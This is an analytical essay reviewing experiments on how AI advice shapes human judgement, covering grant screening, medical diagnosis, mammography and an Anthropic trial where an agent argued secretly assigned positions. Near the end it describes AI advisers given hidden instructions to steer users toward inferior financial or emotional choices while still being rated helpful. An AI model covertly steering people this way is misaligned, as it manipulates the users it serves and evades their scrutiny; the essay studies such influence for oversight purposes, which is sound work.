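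For subjective rejections, the researchers found that more clicking was associated with failing more proposals when screeners saw only the verdict. They suggest that these screeners were searching the application for whatever had led GPT-4 to reject it, and that a rationale made the search unnecessary. This is plausible, but the association ran in the same direction when screeners saw a rationale, and the two were not clearly different. Screeners also chose how much to click, so existing doubts about a proposal may have led them to click more.

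Decision times may be more informative. They were about the same in all three conditions, even though screeners in the third had far more text to read. Anyone who read the rationales carefully must have had less time for the proposal itself, so a rationale could reduce independent checking even if the screener worked just as hard.

### Did the rationales make decisions worse?

The results differ between versions of the study. The first, from August 2024, compared screeners' decisions with ratings by outside MIT Solve judges. In the control condition, proposals that screeners passed averaged 0.21 points higher on impact than those they failed. The gap was 0.36 points with a bare verdict and 0.29 with a rationale. The order was similar for innovativeness and fit with the challenge, but on feasibility the rationale condition was slightly ahead. Lane and colleagues wrote that bare verdicts had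 outperformed both other conditions. In their figures, both kinds of AI help beat none, but the differences between the two kinds are small relative to their uncertainty.

The 2025 conference abstract is closer to those figures. It reports that both AI conditions outperformed unaided screening, that verdicts with rationales did no better than verdicts alone, and that the rationales "may" have led screeners to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

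The 2026 version is more negative about rationales. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), it concludes that verdicts alone improved decisions while rationales did not, and that rationales substantially increased false negatives. These are proposals that a screener rejected but an independent expert panel would have advanced. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* reports that screeners also made the opposite error, going along with GPT-4 when it approved proposals that the experts thought were poor.

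The versions may disagree partly because they measure quality differently. Suppose 30 of the 48 proposals deserve to pass. Unaided screeners pass 33, including 23 good ones, and screeners with rationales pass 27, including 20 good ones. These pass rates are close to the real ones, but the rest of the example is invented. Of the proposals passed by screeners with rationales, 74 per cent are good, compared with 70 per cent for unaided screeners, and the gap in quality between passes and rejections is slightly wider. Yet both groups make 17 mistakes, and screeners with rationales reject ten good proposals instead of seven. Comparing the ratings of passed and failed proposals would therefore show an improvement, while counting errors would show no improvement and more wrongful rejections.

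The better measure depends on which error does more harm. A wrongly approved proposal takes up some of an outside judge's time, but the judge can still reject it, whereas a wrongly rejected one is out of the competition. Both benchmarks consist of other people's opinions rather than the projects' later results, so neither is fully ground truth.

The 2026 version attributes the wrongful rejections to a loss of *productive overrides*, cases where the screener overrides a wrong recommendation from the model. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gives figures in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal that experts rated highly, screeners shown only the verdict overrode it 80 per cent of the time, while those also shown a rationale did so 40 per cent of the time.

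This difference is large, but it probably comes from very few proposals. In the 2024 version, screeners overrode 40 per cent of all GPT-4's rejections when they saw only the verdict and 35 per cent when they also saw a rationale. If rationales halved productive overrides and left other overrides unchanged, the 5-point gap would mean that only about an eighth of the rejections, or three or four of the 28, were wrong. The number could be higher if rationales also made people override more of the correct rejections, but that would be another drawback of showing them. With so few proposals, a couple of unusually persuasive rationales could account for much of the result, however many people screened them.

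*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) already recommends withholding rationales when people screen ideas. This seems reasonable for a process like MIT Solve's, since none of the versions reported better decisions with rationales than with bare verdicts. But the evidence that rationales don't help is stronger than the evidence that they do harm, and the experiment used one model, one challenge and a tight time limit.

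### Two further experiments

If rationales generally reduce people's ability to tell good estimates from bad ones, the effect should appear in other tasks. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Each participant saw a table of facts about 20 individuals. Half the participants predicted whether each person earned more than a certain amount, and the other half predicted whether each student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that was right about 70 per cent of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

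The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy, but people followed the model more often when they had them. Only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly compared with the prediction alone, so persuasive language was not the reason. The effect of the moderately persuasive explanations was borderline, and that of the extreme ones was weaker, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. The researchers had predicted that reliance would rise and accuracy would fall as the explanations became more persuasive. A funder therefore could not solve the problem just by asking its model to write in a more measured tone.

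If a model is right 70 per cent of the time, following it 5 points more often, whether it is right or wrong, would raise accuracy by only 2 points, which the experiment may have been too small to detect. But in an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase in reliance occurred on items where the model was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to ignore it. This resembles the loss of productive overrides at MIT Solve, and it appeared in a different task, among members of the public who had no time limit.

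Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a case where explanations helped. They gave 80 university students ten difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of them correctly and four incorrectly. Students who saw only the model's answers got 48.5 per cent of the questions right, less than the 60 per cent they would have got by copying it every time. Those who also saw its explanations got 72.5 per cent right.

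Students who saw the model's explanation agreed with more of its correct answers than students who saw only the answer (89 per cent against 62.5). They also corrected more of its wrong answers (47.5 per cent against 27.5), though they still missed more than half. If they had simply relied on the model more, they would have corrected fewer of its mistakes. The improvement in corrections is less secure than the one in accuracy, because Cohen and colleagues give pairwise comparisons only for accuracy. They also report the same test statistic for both, which is probably a copying error.

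The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a grid of shapes. In one study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37 per cent to 50 per cent after they saw the answer, and was 49 per cent after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation. In a second study, with 100 students, written explanations did not improve accuracy over the answer alone. Students given explanations corrected only 16 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5 per cent for students shown the probability the AI gave to each option.

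In an earlier draft, the researchers used that last contrast to support a stronger claim. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts that they first called their paper "The Persuasion Paradox" and argued that fluent explanations systematically increase people's confidence and reliance. In August 2026 they changed the title and dropped the word "persuasion". The difference in corrected errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.055), and each condition had only 20 students. The revised conclusion, that the best form of support depends on the task, fits their results much better.

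### Can the reader check the reasons?

Rationales may help when readers can check them, which would explain these mixed results. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can check each step of an explanation against the text and may find an error. In the prediction task, an explanation might cite a student's ten absences. Participants could confirm the number but had no good way of knowing how much absences matter. At MIT Solve, screeners could look for a prototype in the application, but they had no such way to check whether a proposal was worth a reviewer's time. The rationales increased GPT-4's influence only on questions of this second kind.

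The visual puzzles are a harder case, because they too contain everything needed to check an answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest that students found it difficult to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions. If so, the effort of checking matters, not just whether checking is possible. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* makes a similar point about a reading comprehension experiment. Checking the AI's summary and explanation took as much work as doing the task, and people accepted the AI's decision without looking into the explanation. A screener with two and a half minutes per proposal may be in the same position, even on the objective criteria.

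Yet ease of checking can't be the only reason. Another group of students saw the same LSAT questions and AI answers, but with explanations written by human experts. They could presumably check these against the text too, yet they got only 55.5 per cent right, 17 percentage points less than the students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations. Something else about ChatGPT-5's explanations must have helped, perhaps their clarity, which students rated higher. The two tasks also used different models, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of the differences between the tasks mattered.

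A reason that is easy to check can also be a poor guide to whether the verdict is right. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI predicted from short biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and showed the keywords it had used. Participants overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the keywords were about gender, such as "he" or "she", than when they were about the job. The gender keywords were easy to spot, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

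A direct test would keep the task, the model and its verdicts the same and vary only how easily people can check the reasons. For example, some screeners could see only the claim that a proposal has no prototype, while others also see a link to the paragraph where the applicant describes the product. If checking is what matters, the second group should override more of the model's wrong rejections without overriding more of its correct ones.

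## Physicians who see the model's diagnosis before or after their own

A physician can often check a model's diagnosis against the patient's symptoms and test results, but she may check it less carefully if she hasn't yet made her own diagnosis. A hospital therefore has to decide whether she sees the model's answer before or after she gives hers. At MIT Solve, GPT-4 wrote its verdicts before the screeners started, so it could influence them but they couldn't influence it. A physician who discusses a case with a model can also influence the model.

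### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six short written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The model was a version of GPT-4 instructed to offer five diagnoses and seven next steps of its own, then compare its answers with the physician's and criticise both.

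In the model-first arm, 27 physicians pasted the vignette into the chat and read the model's analysis before answering. In the physician-first arm, 43 physicians answered using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed. They then pasted in the vignette and their answers, read the model's response and could revise. The researchers randomised sessions of up to five people rather than individuals, which makes chance differences between the arms more likely. One Boston hospital, for example, supplied 56 per cent of the model-first arm and 35 per cent of the other. Physicians who did not know which arm an answer came from graded the 254 completed cases on a 19-point scale.

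Physicians scored an average of 85 per cent with the model first, 82 per cent with the model second and 75 per cent with ordinary resources alone. According to the paper's results section, the model alone averaged 87 per cent on a sample of 30 answers, so the physicians did not outscore it in either order. The abstract gives the model's score as 90 per cent and the discussion gives a median of 89.5, but the 87 per cent average is the figure to compare with the physicians' averages.

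The 75 per cent comes from the physician-first arm's first answers, since no separate group worked without the model. Some of the rise from 75 to 82 could therefore come from looking at the case twice. Comparing those first answers with the model-first arm avoids this problem and shows a gap of about 10 points.

The trial did not establish which order was better, although some press reports have named a winner. The overall difference was 3 points in favour of showing the model's diagnosis first, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one in either direction.

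The difference was clearer on the final diagnosis and next steps, where the model-first arm scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95 per cent interval 1.1 to 16). These questions carry only four of the 19 marks, so the gap is about a third of a mark, but their answers would affect a patient most. The result is fragile, however, because Everett and colleagues compared the arms with a t-test, which ignores that each physician answered several cases. If a fifth of the variation in scores came from differences between physicians, a corrected interval would just include zero.

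The gap could also have causes other than the order in which physicians saw the model's answer. Six physicians, all in the physician-first arm, did not follow the instructions, for instance by pasting in the vignette without their answers. In 10 per cent of the cases in that arm, the model left out the comparison it was supposed to provide. The model's advice was also less independent in that arm, because its input included the physician's answers.

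### When the model copies the physician

The model's instructions were to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. To see whether it did, Everett and colleagues took 29 conversations from each arm and compared the model's diagnoses with those of the physicians in the physician-first arm. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48 per cent of the time when it had seen the physician's answers, and 3 per cent of the time when it had seen only the vignette. For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 per cent.

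This is anchoring in reverse, in which the physician's answer influences the model's. It happens easily because a language model generates its reply from everything in the conversation, and an instruction to ignore part of the text does not remove it. It can also make the model less useful, because if three of its five diagnoses repeat the physician's, at most two can be new to her.

The percentages represent 14 conversations against one, from only two of the six vignettes, and the researchers looked for the effect after noticing it in the transcripts. But a difference that large is unlikely to be luck, and some of the same researchers found it again when they reran the trial's cases with GPT-4o in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). The share of runs in which the model's list included at least three of the physician's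 diagnoses rose from 8 per cent to 79 per cent once the model had seen them.

A physician who does not know that her answer can influence the model's will give too much weight to its agreement. Suppose she is 60 per cent sure of a diagnosis, and a model working independently would list it 90 per cent of the time if it is correct and 30 per cent of the time if it is wrong. Finding it on the model's list should then raise her confidence to 82 per cent. If the model has read her answer, it might list the diagnosis 95 per cent of the time when it is correct and 80 per cent when it is wrong, and its agreement should raise her confidence only to 64 per cent. In the trial, about 96 per cent of physicians in both arms said that seeing the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list.

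What the physician tells the model can make its answers better or worse. Lopez and colleagues gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations, sometimes adding notes from an imaginary colleague. Compared with their results without notes, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20 percentage points more often on average when the notes included it, and 5 points less often when the notes left it out.

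Sharing one's notes helps less than those averages suggest. Part of the gain comes from the model copying the notes, and a physician who already has the right diagnosis on her list learns little when the model repeats it. The loss comes in cases where she has missed the diagnosis and most needs a second opinion. The model can also repeat her mistakes as recommendations. The misleading notes included some next steps that expert raters thought could contribute to a patient's death, and GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent of these at least once in 20 attempts.

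GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis 30 percentage points less often after reading misleading notes, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting was unaffected. When someone argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 97 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 or 7 per cent for the versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering. But those versions also accepted a valid correction only about a quarter of the time, so their resistance to wrong arguments doesn't show that they weigh arguments well. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently.

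Adding a statement to the conversation that the physician was not confident in her reasoning restored most or all of the accuracy that the three models tested had lost to misleading notes, and it kept the benefit of good notes. Lopez and colleagues also recommend that physicians ask easily swayed models for a diagnosis before sharing their own.

That advice concerns what the model is given first, not what the physician sees first. Everett's trial linked the two because everything happened in one chat. A hospital could separate them by running the model on the patient's record in the background and releasing its answer only after the physician has saved hers. The two opinions would then be formed independently. The main difficulty is that real records, unlike vignettes, often contain earlier doctors' suspicions, which could still influence the model's answer.

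### Skin images and deference

Research on dermatology seems to favour having physicians make their own diagnosis before they see the model's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. Zewe's article for MIT describes the same study, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence. Both name Orson Xu as the lead author and *Nature Medicine* as the journal, which published the paper on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

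In an earlier version of the paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. Everyone judged 12 images. Half the participants answered alone and then again with the AI's suggestion. The others answered with the suggestion on screen and then reconsidered with it hidden. By the end, both groups had seen the same information.

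The order had no detectable effect on final accuracy. The two orders differed by half a percentage point among the public, with an interval of about 2 points either way, and by 2 points among physicians, with an interval from −9 to 5. The results of the dermatology study and Everett's trial therefore agree on overall accuracy. The apparent conflict is about deference, which Everett and colleagues did not measure in physicians.

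The evidence on deference is also weaker than the Columbia article implies. Xu and colleagues called people "deferential" if the AI had also got right every image they got right. Among the public, seeing the AI's suggestion first raised the share of deferential people by 8 percentage points on average, but this was not statistically significant after adjustment. The largest rise among physicians was 19 points, when the suggestion came with an explanation written by a language model. The 153 physicians were split across four kinds of explanation and two orders, with about 19 in each combination, so a 19-point rise is three or four physicians.

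The measure of deference is also crude. The AI was wrong on only two or three of the 12 images, and any physician who got all of those wrong could count as deferential, whatever the reason. Physicians working alone put the correct disease first only 11.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, about three-quarters of them would miss every image the AI got wrong even if it had no influence on them. Because physicians were randomly assigned to one of the two orders, this does not create a difference between the orders, but it makes a real difference harder to detect.

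The physicians' low scores also weaken the finding that they, unlike the public, resisted wrong advice. They would rarely have been right on their own, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Medical students deferred more than physicians on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise helps.

The AI in this study was an image classifier that gave the same suggestion whatever the participant had said. Answering first therefore could not bias the advice, although it could in Everett's trial. This may be one reason a physician-first order could look better with skin images than in a conversation with GPT-4.

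### Trials with wrong advice

Neither study shows directly how much wrong diagnostic advice from a language model harms a physician's reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested this. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were error-free for half the physicians. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

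Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 per cent interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all of that loss came from the three flawed vignettes, it was about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

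No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial shows that bad advice is much worse than good advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. A physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have tended to score lower than a colleague given the right answer, because she had to find it herself. Part of the 14-point difference is therefore the missing benefit of good advice, and only the rest is automation bias. The trial also doesn't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it.

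Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce this bias. Their 72 physicians, also trained in AI, each evaluated six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the vignettes contained planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. This second group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

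The intervention may have worked simply by showing physicians which answers were wrong. Three other models could probably recognise many of the errors that the researchers inserted. Qazi and colleagues call the intervention a behavioural nudge, which suggests that it made physicians think harder, but a physician can follow a red light without examining the case more closely. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

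If the gain came mostly from the lights, it may shrink in practice. ChatGPT's own mistakes are more likely than planted ones to be shared by other models, perhaps because the models learned from similar texts or because the case is misleading. The lights would then be green on some of the most dangerous cases. A green light is itself an estimate that could make the physician less likely to check.

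### Missed cancers and false alarms

A physician can examine a wrong suggestion, but nothing on the screen prompts her to look for a problem the model failed to mention. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied both kinds of error with ten experienced readers from the UK's breast screening programme. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with commercial image-analysis software that marks suspicious areas. The researchers chose a set in which the software had missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms, rather than planting errors.

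On the 14 missed cancers, the median reader's detection rate was 71 per cent without the software and 39 per cent with it, which means overlooking about four or five more cancers. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer pauses on these images with the software, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. On the 14 false alarms, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of the women with the software, compared with 21 per cent without it.

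Surprisingly, false alarms made readers better at recognising healthy tissue. The software also showed how suspicious each area was on a scale up to 100, and it marked anything scoring 10 or more, so a false alarm could carry a low score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with marks of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it on their own, but only two did with the software. A low score next to a worrying area may have reassured them, in which case the false alarm worked more like a correct all-clear.

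The order of the rounds could also explain both results. Every reader worked without the software first, so the second round also differed in timing and familiarity. If readers had become more reluctant to flag anything by then, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. However, Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as finding that eye movements changed only when the software was wrong. General reluctance would probably have affected the other images too. The study still needs repeating with the order of the rounds randomised and with more than ten readers.

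Studies with planted errors suggest that experience only partly protects physicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

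Highlighting the areas of an image behind the software's conclusion may help physicians reject wrong advice. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with deliberately wrong advice. They followed the wrong advice in 36 per cent of those cases when it came without an explanation and in about 17 per cent when the software highlighted the areas it had relied on. A highlighted area is easy to check, but highlighting would help less when the software had missed a cancer, because it would mark the wrong place or nothing at all.

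### Choosing an order

The better order for a physician, like the value of showing her an estimate at all, depends on how often the model is wrong. Take some invented figures. With the model first, she makes the correct diagnosis 95 per cent of the time when the model is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong. If she answers first and then sees the model, the figures are 88 and 55 per cent. For a model that is right with probability *p*, the model-first order is more accurate when

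95*p* + 30(1 − *p*) > 88*p* + 55(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 0.78. With a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, she would be correct in 88.5 per cent of cases if she saw it first and 84.7 if she saw it second. With a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, the figures are 75.5 and 78.1, and she should answer first.

The threshold changes a lot if the physician can spot the model's errors. One physician in Everett's trial noticed that the model had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual cut-off. If most errors were this easy to catch, a physician might be right in 50 per cent of the cases the model gets wrong, even after seeing its answer first. Showing the model's answer first would then be better for any model that is right more than 42 per cent of the time. A missed cancer or an omitted diagnosis is harder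 to catch because nothing in the model's answer looks wrong. The safest check for such errors is an opinion the physician formed before seeing the model's.

This would explain why Everett's physicians did at least as well when they saw the model's diagnosis first. GPT-4 was more accurate than they were, so relying on it usually helped. It might also explain the opposite result in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, where a radiologist gave the final verdict on each mammogram after a first reading by either AI or another radiologist. The AI was right 74 per cent of the time and the first radiologists 84.5 per cent. The second radiologists made up much of this difference, but final accuracy was still only 80.8 per cent after the AI's reading, compared with 85 per cent after a colleague's.

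Anchoring may be weaker in clinical practice, because physicians talk to patients and gather their own information. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. A statistical classifier could not distinguish notes written by physicians who had this help from notes written by those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying from the chatbot, but a classifier could miss a wrong diagnosis that a few physicians had adopted from it.

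A hospital that always shows physicians the model's diagnosis first will have no record of their unaided diagnoses, so it will have no good way to learn which order it should use. It could avoid this by having physicians give their own diagnoses first in a randomly chosen tenth of cases.

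## Analysts whose AI agent was assigned an opinion at random

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested how far an AI agent determines expert choices that have no right answer. For example, two competent analysts evaluating the same farm programme may measure its benefits differently without either making a mistake. Researchers therefore can't plant a wrong answer and count the analysts who follow it, as they can with physicians and diagnoses. The randomised trial involved 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to estimate what a programme or treatment changed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the paper in October 2026.

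### What the analysts had to decide

Each participant acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its members, and its board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent to be worth keeping. Participants worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs from a user's instructions. They then submitted an estimate of the service's effect, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

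To get an estimate, they had to make four choices. The design figure that Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes gives two defensible options for each:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare their productivity levels, adjusting for other differences between them |
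| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Each farm counts equally | Larger producers count more |

The first choice arose because the board hadn't defined "productivity". Suppose a farm harvests 5 tonnes per hectare at a cost of $1,000, and after joining the service it harvests 5.3 tonnes at a cost of $1,040. Its yield per hectare rises by 6 per cent, which meets the board's threshold, but its yield per dollar rises by only 1.9 per cent, which doesn't. An analyst could defend using yield per hectare because land is limited and harvests are easier to record than costs. She could defend using yield per dollar because members live on what is left after costs, and a bigger harvest may not help them much if they had to buy more fertiliser to get it.

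In the trial, a coin flip decided which of these arguments the agent would make. Separate flips decided its position on each of the other three choices and on the final recommendation. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the agent received its side in hidden instructions. It had to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. But it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

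### Why a coin flip measures influence

Herdağdelen and colleagues note that the usual way of studying overreliance requires ground truth, which these choices don't have. Agreement with the agent wouldn't show that it had influenced the analysts, because they might have learned from the same textbooks the model was trained on.

When a coin flip decides the agent's opinion, shared textbooks can't explain why analysts' choices vary with that opinion. Suppose 86 per cent of analysts whose agent favours yield per hectare choose that measure, but only 14 per cent of those whose agent favours yield per dollar do. The difference of 72 percentage points is the agent's influence. If nobody picks an option just to defy the agent, 72 per cent of analysts would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. The other 28 per cent would have made the same choice regardless, and half of them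 got an agent that agreed with them. Like the anchoring index, this measure includes reasonable adjustment as well as bias.

### How often the analysts followed the agent

The real figures match that example. Participants took the agent's side in 86 per cent of their analytical choices, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, and Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the agent's effect at 72 percentage points (p < 0.001). Each of the 50 participants made four choices, which may be related. Even if each person's four choices counted as a single observation, the 95 per cent interval around 86 would run only from about 76 to 96. Cornelißen points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. That is a flaw, but it could hardly explain an effect this large.

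The side the agent took on the final recommendation had much less effect. It shifted recommendations by 17 percentage points, which is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.069). The 95 per cent interval implied by that p-value is about −1 to 35 points if the test was two-sided, and somewhat wider if it was one-sided. Participants were 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent favoured that policy, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.110).

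The effect may be smaller partly because an analyst had less freedom by then. If her estimate was 6 per cent and the board's threshold was 3 to 4, she could hardly recommend discontinuing the service, whatever opinion the agent was assigned. The agent could still affect the recommendation by affecting the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the sides assigned to the agent on the four analytical choices correctly predicted 82 per cent of recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

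The 82 per cent is less reliable than the 86. With 16 possible combinations of sides and at most 50 recommendations, a statistical model fitted and tested on the same people would look more accurate than it would on new people. The task also made this result likely. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, about the size of the threshold. If all 16 combinations had given an estimate of around 10 per cent, the agent's sides would have predicted very little.

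When the agent disagreed with a position that a participant had already taken, the participant switched 60 per cent of the time, 53 points more often than when the agent agreed (p < 0.001). This result probably rests on few cases, because the agent stated its side first on 77 per cent of the choices. Participants can have spoken first on no more than about 46 choices, and the agent would have opposed them on roughly half of those.

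### Fewer mistakes and less independence

The four choices had no right answers, but participants could make clear mistakes in their code or methods. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6 per cent of the analyses done with the agent and 55 per cent of those done without it. The median analyst took 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. The agent may therefore have improved the work while making it less independent. But only 11 people worked without the agent, and they had chosen to, so they may have differed from the other 50 in skill or working habits.

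Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. Experience may still offer some protection, because a trial of 50 people could miss a difference of ten points or more between experienced and inexperienced analysts. Experience seemed to help in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), in which twenty professionals took the same data-science hiring assessment with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often slowed down to break up the task and examine the agent's output.

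The two studies are compatible. An expert can recognise an invalid solution, but her expertise gives her no reason to reject a defensible method. Training analysts to catch errors might therefore do little to make their choice of method more independent.

### What the analysts said afterwards

Participants remembered most of their choices accurately. When explaining those choices, however, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, adds that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence, but none suspected that a coin flip had decided the agent's opinion.

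Participants were asked why they had made their choices, so some press accounts read too much into the 15 per cent when they treat it as the share who admitted that the agent had influenced them. An analyst who chose yield per hectare would naturally give reasons for using that measure, and she might not mention a human colleague who had suggested it either. Some participants might also have given the same standard reasons without the agent's help, though this is less plausible for the near-verbatim answers.

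The ownership ratings are also ambiguous because they concerned the final recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was small and uncertain. An analyst who compared her estimate with the threshold and drew the obvious conclusion took that last step herself, even if the agent had settled the choices behind the estimate.

Still, the results show why an employer can't measure the agent's influence by asking analysts about it. To know whether the agent influenced her, an analyst would have to know what she would have chosen if it had argued for the other side, and she never saw that happen. An honest and thoughtful answer could therefore be wrong. Her confidence wouldn't reveal the influence either, since participants who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as the rest. The Tucson estate agents had the same difficulty recognizing the influence of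 the listing price, which few of them named as a main consideration.

Asking whether the agent was helpful doesn't solve the problem. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Two of the three advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, and they shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios. Yet 87 and 79 per cent of participants called those two advisers helpful, against 97.5 per cent for the neutral one. An organisation might notice a drop of that size across hundreds of users, but it could learn almost nothing from one person's rating.

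A funder could test whether a model influences its evaluators by using the Anthropic trial's design on old applications, with the model arguing for funding half of them and against funding the other half. Checking conversation logs is easier but gives weaker evidence. The logs can show whether an evaluator took a position before the model did and whether she asked for the case against the model's view. In the trial, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives on 39 per cent of the choices.

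### Persuaded, or going along?

Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants were persuaded or just went along. One analyst might come to believe, perhaps for good reasons, that yield per hectare is the better measure. Another with no view might accept the agent's suggestion just to finish sooner. Both would choose the same option and might later give the same reasons. A follow-up study could distinguish the two cases by giving participants a similar dataset a few weeks later, without the agent. Those who had been persuaded would be more likely to choose the same measure again than those who had gone along.

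Analysts may have found it easy to follow the agent's suggestion because both options were defensible. An analyst who is indifferent between two methods loses nothing by following a suggestion, so the 86 per cent figure doesn't show that she would accept a clearly bad method. Indifference is a less convincing excuse, however, when the methods lead to opposite recommendations. An analyst with no preference should probably then report both estimates, so that the board can see how much depends on the choice.

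The trial's conditions also favoured the agent. Cornelißen reports the researchers' own caveats that they told the agent to argue for one side, used a single task with synthetic data, and recruited people who knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The trial tested only one agent, and nobody's livelihood depended on the recommendation. An agronomist who had worked with the cooperative for years would probably have had firmer views on what productivity means.

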